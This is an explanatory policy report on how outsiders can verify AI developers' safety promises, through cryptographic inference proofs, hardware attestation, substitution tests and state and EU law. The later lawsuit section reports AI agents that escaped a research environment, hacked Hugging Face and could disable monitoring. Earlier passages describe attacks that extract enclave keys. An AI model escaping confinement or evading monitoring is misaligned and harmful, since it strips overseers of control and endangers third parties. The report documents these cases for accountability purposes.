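Each cost is measured against a different way of running a different model, so the costs do not show that Sable is cheaper. At current chip prices, Sable's proof of a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents. But each proof leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a secret model. Sable is therefore suitable for open models, whose weights are already public.

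According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default proves only that one token was the model's top choice to follow the text before it. An optional setting checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check the random choices that chatbots usually make between likely words, and its proofs do not distinguish a reply that the provider cut short from a complete one. Solberg has a rival system to promote, but anyone can test these claims because both teams have released their code.

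Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so that every step has only one right answer. This slightly changes the model. FlashProve's version picks a different top token from the 16-bit original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another, and Sable's differs at 13.7%. A provider that wants to prove its replies must therefore serve the whole-number version, and an auditor should test that version too.

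Mistakes in the software could also make a proof worthless. The FlashProve team wrote its main security guarantees in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the code that runs match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. Anthropic itself describes the work as "intermediate progress" in a passage Constantin quotes.

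Proofs about training are less advanced. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) tested a zero-knowledge proof of training on models with up to 13 billion parameters. For the largest, proving the calculations for a 512-token challenge took 131 seconds, after a separate step to commit to the weights. Developers train frontier models on trillions of tokens, so they could not practically prove a whole run this way, though they might be able to prove small random samples of it.

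### Secure hardware

Instead of proving each calculation, a company can run its program on a chip that reports which program it is running. Many modern processors can set up a *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, a sealed area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner should not be able to read or change it. *Attestation* is a signed statement from such hardware about which program it is running. It works in five steps:

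1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip computes hashes of the software it loads.
3. A user's computer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the hashes and the number with its key. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old statement.
4. The user's computer verifies the signature with the manufacturer's public key, and compares the hashes with those of a program that experts have inspected.
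5. If everything matches, it sends its data in encrypted form, and only the enclave can decrypt them.

Apple has used this method on a large scale since 2024 in Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple promises to use the data only to answer the request, to delete it afterwards, and to make it inaccessible to its own staff. A user's device sends requests only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple publishes the software for researchers to inspect and has offered up to $1 million for ways to break in.

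To spy on its users with altered software, Apple would have to list that software in the log, where researchers could find it, or make its chips produce false statements. The system therefore makes it hard for Apple to break its privacy promise unnoticed. But users still have to trust Apple, because it designs the chips and certifies their keys. Apple reduces this problem a little by having an outside observer monitor its checks of new servers.

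An attacker may defeat an enclave by inferring secrets from side effects such as timing, interfering with it from the surrounding system, or tampering with its memory. The program inside may also have a fault that attestation would not reveal, because attestation shows only which program is running.

Physical tampering is especially important when outsiders want to check an AI company, because the company may own the server. Enclaves usually protect a cloud customer from hackers or the provider's dishonest staff, few of whom can take a server apart unnoticed. Nvidia's guarantee for its H100 chip excludes sophisticated physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. *TEE.fail* (2025), by researchers at two American universities and a security firm, describes a device costing less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. The researchers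 used it to extract an Intel server's attestation key. A company with such a key could sign false statements about its software, so a sceptical auditor would also want to seal or watch the machines.

Signatures also depend on mathematical problems remaining hard to solve. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), FlashProve relies on hash functions, which Anthropic expects to withstand quantum computers too. Many attestation chips still sign with older methods. The two companies did not name the affected algorithms, so outsiders can't yet tell whether those chips are at risk.

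### Showing that customers get the audited model

An audit is of little use to customers if the developer tests one model and serves another. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype that links the two:

1. The auditor and the developer each verify an enclave by attestation. The auditor then sends it encrypted test questions and the developer sends it the encrypted model, so neither sees the other's secret.
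2. The enclave runs the tests and releases a single score, with an attestation that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the test program. This goes into a public log.
3. When a customer wants to use the model, another enclave loads it and compares its hash with the one in the log. If they differ, the enclave stops.
4. The customer receives each reply with an attestation that links the model, its score, the prompt and the reply.

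The auditor also no longer has to trust the developer not to train on the private test questions, because the developer never sees them.

The prototype was slow and expensive. It ran an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on ordinary processors, because the type of enclave it used did not work with AI chips. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens a second and 12 cents on an AI chip without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect that enclaves on suitable AI chips would reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal cost. Users of the prototype had to trust Amazon, which supplied the secure hardware. Running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware would let each user choose whom to trust, but a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the model.

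To save memory, Schnabl and colleagues audited a compressed model, which answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model. Their design allows a developer to audit the compressed model and serve the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model was made from the full one. This greatly weakens the guarantee, because the two models can behave differently, perhaps also in how often they refuse dangerous requests.

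The weights are also only part of what customers use. A developer can relax a filter or give the model web search without changing the hash of the weights. A server's attestation can cover the filters and other software, while a FlashProve proof covers only the model. Brundage and colleagues want an audit's conclusion to lapse when the system changes, and comparing hashes would detect some of those changes automatically.

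A provider that prefers mathematical proof to secure hardware could limit the cost by proving only a sample of its replies. At 72 to 94 times the normal cost, proving one reply in 1,000 would add about 7 to 9% to the bill. Customers, or an auditor acting for them, would have to choose the replies at random after receiving them, so that the provider could not know in advance which ones would be checked. If the provider used a cheaper model for 1% of replies, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those replies.

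Other checks need less computation but offer less secrecy or certainty. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity while it writes a reply, which can reveal changes to the model. The checker needs its own copy of the model to compare against, so this suits an auditor who already has the weights. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to all the intermediate results and reveals a small part of them. On a model with 7 billion parameters, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds and the customer's check about 12 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zero-knowledge proof. But the provider also has to reveal some of the weights.

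### Detecting a substitute from its replies

Most customers get no proof of which model they are using and can judge only by its replies. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) examines how they might detect *model substitution*, in which a provider secretly uses a different model from the one it advertises. Asking the model its name is unreliable because the provider can instruct it to give any name. Standard test questions can also fail because the provider can recognise them and send only those to the advertised model.

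*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares a provider's replies with those of a genuine copy of the model. In a simplified version, the auditor gives the copy the same prompt 99 times, adds the provider's reply and ranks all 100 replies by how typical they are of the genuine model. If the provider uses the same model, its reply is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. Over many prompts, a cluster of high or low ranks is evidence of a substitute. The prompts look like ordinary use, so the provider cannot easily detect them.

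A provider may substitute a cheaper model for only a few requests. This is hard to detect because honest providers also change a model's replies, for example by adding hidden instructions or adjusting how randomly it chooses words. Such settings tend to shift all the replies a little, whereas occasional substitution leaves most replies normal and makes a few very unusual for the advertised model. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a detection method based on this difference. In tests on real services and artificial mixtures, the method detected low rates of substitution with few queries and rarely flagged honest providers.

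These methods work best for open models that other companies resell, since an auditor can download a genuine copy. Only the developer has a closed model's weights, unless it gives an auditor access. An auditor who has tested such a model could keep a large set of its replies and compare later replies against it. But a statistical test can miss a small change that comparing hashes would detect, such as brief retraining that affects only how the model handles one dangerous subject.

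### Where technical proof stops

These tools can prove which program ran on which data, but not that the program was a good test. A developer could commit to 200 easy biology questions, run them in an enclave and publish valid evidence that its model passed. Someone who understands biology still has to judge the questions, and needs to see at least some of them to do so.

A proof about one model also does not show that the developer has no others. The absence of other models is hard to prove because the evidence would have to cover every chip the company uses. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, proposes devices that record the traffic on a data centre's network. Inspectors would select records at random and rerun the calculations to check that only approved models had been running. This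 could reveal a secret model in a monitored data centre, but not in one unknown to inspectors. To find a hidden data centre, they would have to look at chip sales, electricity use or rented servers, none of which comes with a cryptographic proof.

A computer also cannot check a promise whose meaning is in dispute. With complete and reliable records, OpenAI could have proved that programs labelled "safety research" used 20% of its chips, but not that those programs should count as safety research.

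Cryptography also doesn't give anyone the power to make a company keep its promises. Anthropic's critics could already compare the old and new versions of its safety policy, but they couldn't stop the company from dropping its commitment to pause.

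## How law can make a promise enforceable

Unlike a cryptographic proof or a voluntary audit, law can penalize a company for breaking a promise and give officials the power to demand records the company would rather keep private. Laws that apply to AI companies vary widely in both respects. Some only punish a company for misleading people, while others let officials test its models whether or not it has promised anything.

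### Punishing a false promise

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. No company has to promise annual privacy checks, but TRUSTe did, and the FTC could act when it failed to carry them out. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement on deception, it has to show three things:

1. The company made a claim, left something out or did something that could mislead.
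2. This was likely to mislead consumers who were acting reasonably.
3. It was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what consumers chose or did.

The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Its staff can demand documents and testimony during an investigation, so they can see far more than a journalist can, but only at the few companies they investigate.

A first offence usually costs a company little. The FTC normally orders it to stop, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ended the agency's main way of recovering consumers' money through the courts. Breaking an order costs much more, at over $50,000 per violation. Facebook's first privacy order carried no fine, but the company later paid $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated that order.

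OpenAI's promise to give 20% of its compute to one area of safety research would be difficult to pursue as a deception case. The promise was specific enough to turn out false, but probably few people chose ChatGPT because of it, so it may not have been material. A company can also make such a promise sincerely and later change its mind, so an investigator would look for evidence that OpenAI had never expected to keep it, such as its chief technology officer's reported remark that the commitment had never been realistic.

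Under deception law, vague promises are safer for companies than specific ones. A company that says it "takes privacy seriously" has made no claim that anyone could prove false, and courts treat most such language as harmless boasting. A company that says nothing about insider threats also faces little legal risk. Every number and date adds risk, so a cautious lawyer will change "20% of our compute" to "substantial resources", and outsiders lose the detail they need to check the promise.

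Investors have stronger protection than customers. A company that sells shares to the American public is liable for misleading omissions in its registration documents as well as for false statements. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, a plainer warning than the "not yet by a factor of 2" in its August risk report. Its research had progressed since August, so the law may not explain the difference, but a company has good reason to word its disclosures more carefully when misleading ones could cost it money.

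### Making companies follow their own frameworks

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, removes the option of saying nothing. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), these large developers must:

- publish a safety framework that covers ten topics, from capability thresholds to the security of model weights, and comply with it;
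- publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months;
- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them, and tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

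Under SB 53, developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic's agreement with METR allowed METR to disclose redactions, but SB 53 legally requires developers to give readers a similar notice.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether a developer is following its framework. Nobody has to show that a consumer relied on them. But the ban excludes statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" could be difficult to judge under this rule, because a court would have to decide whether a technically accurate phrase was misleading, and whether a statement about the speed of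 research was about catastrophic risk at all.

The law sets few requirements for how good a framework must be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's legislative analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls the bill "very light-touch" and notes that it sets no particular standards for what developers disclose. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes a reason within 30 days. This appears to let it loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and publish the reason almost four weeks later. SB 53 therefore does much more to deter companies from breaking their promises than from changing them.

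The law's incident rules are narrower than the term "critical safety incident" suggests. An incident qualifies only if it involves death or injury from stolen weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), or a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. OpenAI waited 29 days to tell the Australian government about the Medicare breach, nearly twice the 15-day limit, but the breach probably fell outside the definition because nobody was killed or injured. The 15 days also start only when the company discovers the incident, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one with good monitoring.

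Employees now have more protection than they did when OpenAI was threatening departing employees' equity. A developer may not use a contract to stop covered employees from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the state attorney general or federal authorities, and may not punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. However, the rules cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, which leaves out many engineers, and late amendments removed contractors. The rules also don't protect employees who publish their concerns in a magazine. Other California law protects employees more generally when they report violations to the authorities.

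### Three state laws and one disputed breach

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature then brought the act closer to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026 and that it will take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that adds a compulsory audit.

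| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 1 January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, or more for repeat breaches | $1 million, then $3 million |

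Summaries differ on New York's maximum penalties. BillTrack50 lists a maximum of $3 million for later violations under the Assembly's version of the amendment, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation.

One advantage of New York's law is the supervisor it creates, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write detailed rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that large developers must file disclosure statements with the state, renew them every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. Like American bank supervisors, the office thus gets industry money that no single company can withhold.

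In California only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the maximum of $1 million per violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company in the "large" class. The company in the earlier example saves $10 million by breaking its promise. Even if detection were certain, the penalty would not deter it unless a court counted more than ten violations or bad publicity added enough to its losses. An earlier version of SB 53 set the maximum at $10 million.

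In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, in which it said it would assign each new model one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra gave no tiers for any of the four dangers.

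OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it complied, and that the framework explains how its existing practices align with regulation. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, but the Midas Project points out that this does not cover loss of control. OpenAI seems to have departed from the newer framework if it never assigned the tiers, and may have failed to publish results that SB 53 requires if it assigned them privately. Its best answer is probably that its other tests were the same assessment under different names, which may be true for cyberattacks but is harder to argue for loss of control.

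The critics could point to a legal duty, whereas under a voluntary policy they could only have complained. They needed no access to OpenAI's files because the system cards were public. But OpenAI would pay at most $3 million for three violations, and the law
 leaves the content of the frameworks to the companies. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," said Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder. So a company that learns from this dispute may publish a framework with fewer tiers.

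### Outside review that a company cannot refuse

Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers hire outside auditors, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. An early version of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that this date would give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow. Later amendments removed the audit requirement.

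Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Starting in 2028, developers with revenue above $500 million must hire an independent third party each year to check that they comply with the law. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* adds that only the state's attorney general can enforce it. According to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, companies must also publish redacted audit reports. The White House accord does not require its signatories to do so.

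A developer has less power over its auditor when the law requires the audit than when the developer volunteers for it. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories did under Gujarat's old system. The auditor also checks only compliance with the law, so a developer with a modest framework could pass, as one with modest controls could under the White House accord.

Under the European Union's AI Act, officials can get round that problem by examining the models themselves. The Act puts its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, belongs to this class. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter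 on safety and security, and Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's duties by some other means.

Under the safety chapter, a developer sends a report on each such model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. It also reports serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm, and has independent evaluators assess the model. The code excuses developers from this outside evaluation in some cases, for instance if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched in good time and could not find a qualified evaluator. With so few evaluators available, the second exception could matter a lot.

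The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against these developers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. A 5% chance of that fine is an expected loss of €15 million, which would outweigh any smaller saving from a breach. This penalty could therefore deter a breach that California's could not.

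Developers give the AI Office their full reports but have to give the public a summary at most, so a European who distrusts a developer would have to trust the office instead. The office at least does not depend on the developer for money or permission.

Europe has more experience with compulsory audits of social media. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Its rules on independence are stricter than anything in the White House accord. In the year before the audit, the auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the matters under audit. It also cannot audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. The platform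 must publish the audit and, if it receives recommendations, explain within a month what it will do about them.

The first audit reports came out in late 2024. Many of the Act's duties use words like "diligent" and "effective" without setting a numerical threshold, so auditors needed benchmarks to test compliance with them. Platforms had to give auditors the benchmarks they used internally. This resembles PwC's reliance on Facebook's own assertions, although a platform's auditor can reject its benchmarks.

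The case of the social network X shows why an official investigator is useful alongside the auditors. The Commission opened an investigation in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the first audit reports were due, so it did not need an auditor to identify what to investigate. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches. X sold "verified" badges without meaningfully checking who was behind an account, its public archive of advertisements lacked important information, and it obstructed researchers who were entitled to its public data. The last two breaches made it harder for outsiders to check the platform themselves.

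The Commission could reach these conclusions largely by using the service, reading X's terms and asking researchers what had happened to their applications. Outsiders can see less of an AI developer's internal tests, so the AI Office will depend more on its power to demand records. The Commission also took almost two years to fine X after opening the case. In that time, a frontier developer may replace its flagship model several times.

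### California's case against OpenAI

A state can sue an AI company without a law about AI. On 16 November 2026, Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI over a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents that should have been confined to a research environment. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it.

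The complaint rests on two older laws. The first, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits illegal, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it had ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The second is public nuisance, which covers conduct that endangers the community at large, whether or not the company made a promise. Bonta argues that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous and tested them in an environment they could escape.

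*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state has asked a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from the risky ones, and pay civil penalties. The Unfair Competition Law allows only $2,500 per violation, but judges have some freedom in how they count violations. If a judge found that OpenAI had misled 100,000 people and counted each as a violation, the maximum would be $250 million. This may be one reason to prefer the Unfair Competition Law to the newer SB 53, which the title page of the complaint does not cite. Another may be that an attack with no deaths and less than $1 billion in damage fits badly into SB 53's definition of a critical incident.

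OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, created a framework for identifying misbehaviour by agents, and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. The fact that other laboratories have the same problem could help OpenAI against the nuisance claim, because a court may ask what a reasonable developer would have done. It is much less relevant to the claim that OpenAI misled people, because a company can describe its safeguards accurately even if they are weak.

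The investigation has already produced a total that OpenAI's disclosures did not, and outsiders need such a total to judge how selective a company's reporting is. By mid-October the company's public page listed 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents. Bonta alleges that OpenAI has admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. If both counts use the same definition, the public had seen fewer than a quarter of the incidents that OpenAI knew about. The definitions may well differ, since a brief escape that harmed nobody could be included in one count and not the other.

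Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, and 47 days later he complained that the company had answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the accusation that OpenAI repeatedly obstructed the investigation. OpenAI's statement about constructive engagement implicitly disputes this. Now that Bonta has sued, a judge can order the company to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath. Unlike Anthropic, which could decline a parliamentary committee's request, OpenAI would face sanctions if it disobeyed.

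Lawsuits come after the harm and take years, and the public learns only what reaches open court. They can also discourage companies from disclosing problems they find. Boone notes that Bonta cited OpenAI's own reports that its agents could disable monitoring and that more capable models are harder to supervise. A rival's lawyers may decide it is safer not to publish such findings. SB 53 handles this better in one respect, because it exempts companies' incident reports from public records requests, but the exemption also keeps those reports from the public.

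A settlement can turn an old dispute into a checkable promise. In August 2026 Meta settled claims about harm to children's mental health for $17 billion, according to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) and the office's related releases. Meta also agreed to time limits and age checks for young users and to have an independent auditor check its compliance. Such terms, at least where they are specific, meet all four tests of a checkable promise, since they name a checker and a court can punish a breach. OpenAI may face similar demands from several states. According to Fischer's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*, Florida sued the company and Altman in June, alleging that they had concealed ChatGPT's risks while marketing it.

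### The dispute in Congress

The United States has no federal equivalent of SB 53. On 24 September 2026, a bipartisan group of 25 attorneys general urged Congress to create one. They asked for safety testing led by experts whom federal regulators select and direct, and for government investigators with direct access to companies' books and records. They also wanted findings made public after incidents, and states to remain free to pass stricter laws. Five days later, on the day of the White House accord, a bill for mandatory safety reviews stalled in Congress.

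Anthropic had made its own proposal in June. Dario Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains why the company had previously asked only for transparency. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so early rules could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thinks the evidence has changed, mainly because Anthropic's models became so good at finding security flaws. He now wants frontier models to undergo checks similar to those the Federal Aviation Administration makes on aircraft.

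Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* summarises a proposal that would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, from companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in spending on AI research. These companies would publish regular risk reports and have at least one qualified independent evaluator publish a review of them. The government could block or deter the release of a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe, and fines would depend on worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations. Anthropic opposed letting a federal law override state laws unless the federal law was at least as strong as this proposal.

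In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. They had three main objections:

- Evaluators would need no licence. In his June essay Amodei had suggested either a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects.
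- The government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent.
- The bill would override some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

The second objection is the most serious. METR and Anthropic could not agree on whether the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold, even with access to the same evidence. A government lawyer would find it very hard to prove from such evidence that a catastrophe was imminent, and might succeed only once it was too late to help. A worrying test result could, however, meet the June proposal's standard of "significant risk".

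Anthropic has a reason to want a demanding standard for blocking models, because officials could abuse that power. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after it refused the military's contract terms, and a government that could block releases more easily might do so to punish a developer for its politics. The June proposal also called for safeguards against misuse. But a court can protect a company from arbitrary decisions without requiring proof that harm is imminent. Congress could, for example, let the government delay a release for 30 days based on an evaluator's report and require stronger evidence for a longer ban.

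### Objections to compulsory rules

Compliance is a heavier burden for small companies, which have fewer lawyers and less revenue to cover the costs. Legislators have mostly responded by exempting them. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, the cheapest kind of audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would cost at most about 0.12% of annual revenue, and a more thorough one about 0.2%. These figures exclude staff time and delayed releases, which could cost far more than the auditor's fee.

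Exempting small companies may leave some dangerous models unregulated. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The committee that analysed SB 53 also noted that dangerous models may need less computing power as training becomes more efficient. To address this, SB 53 has a state department recommend new definitions every year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Regulators could instead base the threshold on what a model can do, but developers would then have to test a model to find out whether the law applied.

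A second objection is that the tests are too immature for law. Amodei quotes the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs, and a rule that required today's tests could force companies to keep running them after better ones appeared. This is a strong argument against writing a pass mark for loss of control into a statute, but a weak one against requiring access, records and honest reporting, because an auditor can establish whether a company ran a test without knowing how well the test predicts disaster. Waiting can also discourage people from training as auditors. California delayed audits so that the profession could grow, then removed the requirement, which took away much of the reason to train. Illinois' fixed date in 2028 gives companies and auditors a deadline to prepare for.

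Critics also worry that large companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. Anthropic supported SB 53, helped to pass the laws in New York and Illinois, and drafted a federal bill. It can afford compliance, and a law modelled on what it already does would cost it less than it would cost a rival. But such laws cover only large companies, and much of the industry fought SB 53. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it, and three other business groups opposed it unless it was amended. The legislature then removed the audits and cut the maximum penalty by 90%. In this case, companies gained more from weakening the law than from using it to keep out competitors.

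Large companies could still weaken the checks on them after a law passes, by hiring lenient auditors or offering officials better-paid jobs. The attorneys general wanted regulators to select the experts who lead safety testing, but none of the three state laws does this for frontier developers.
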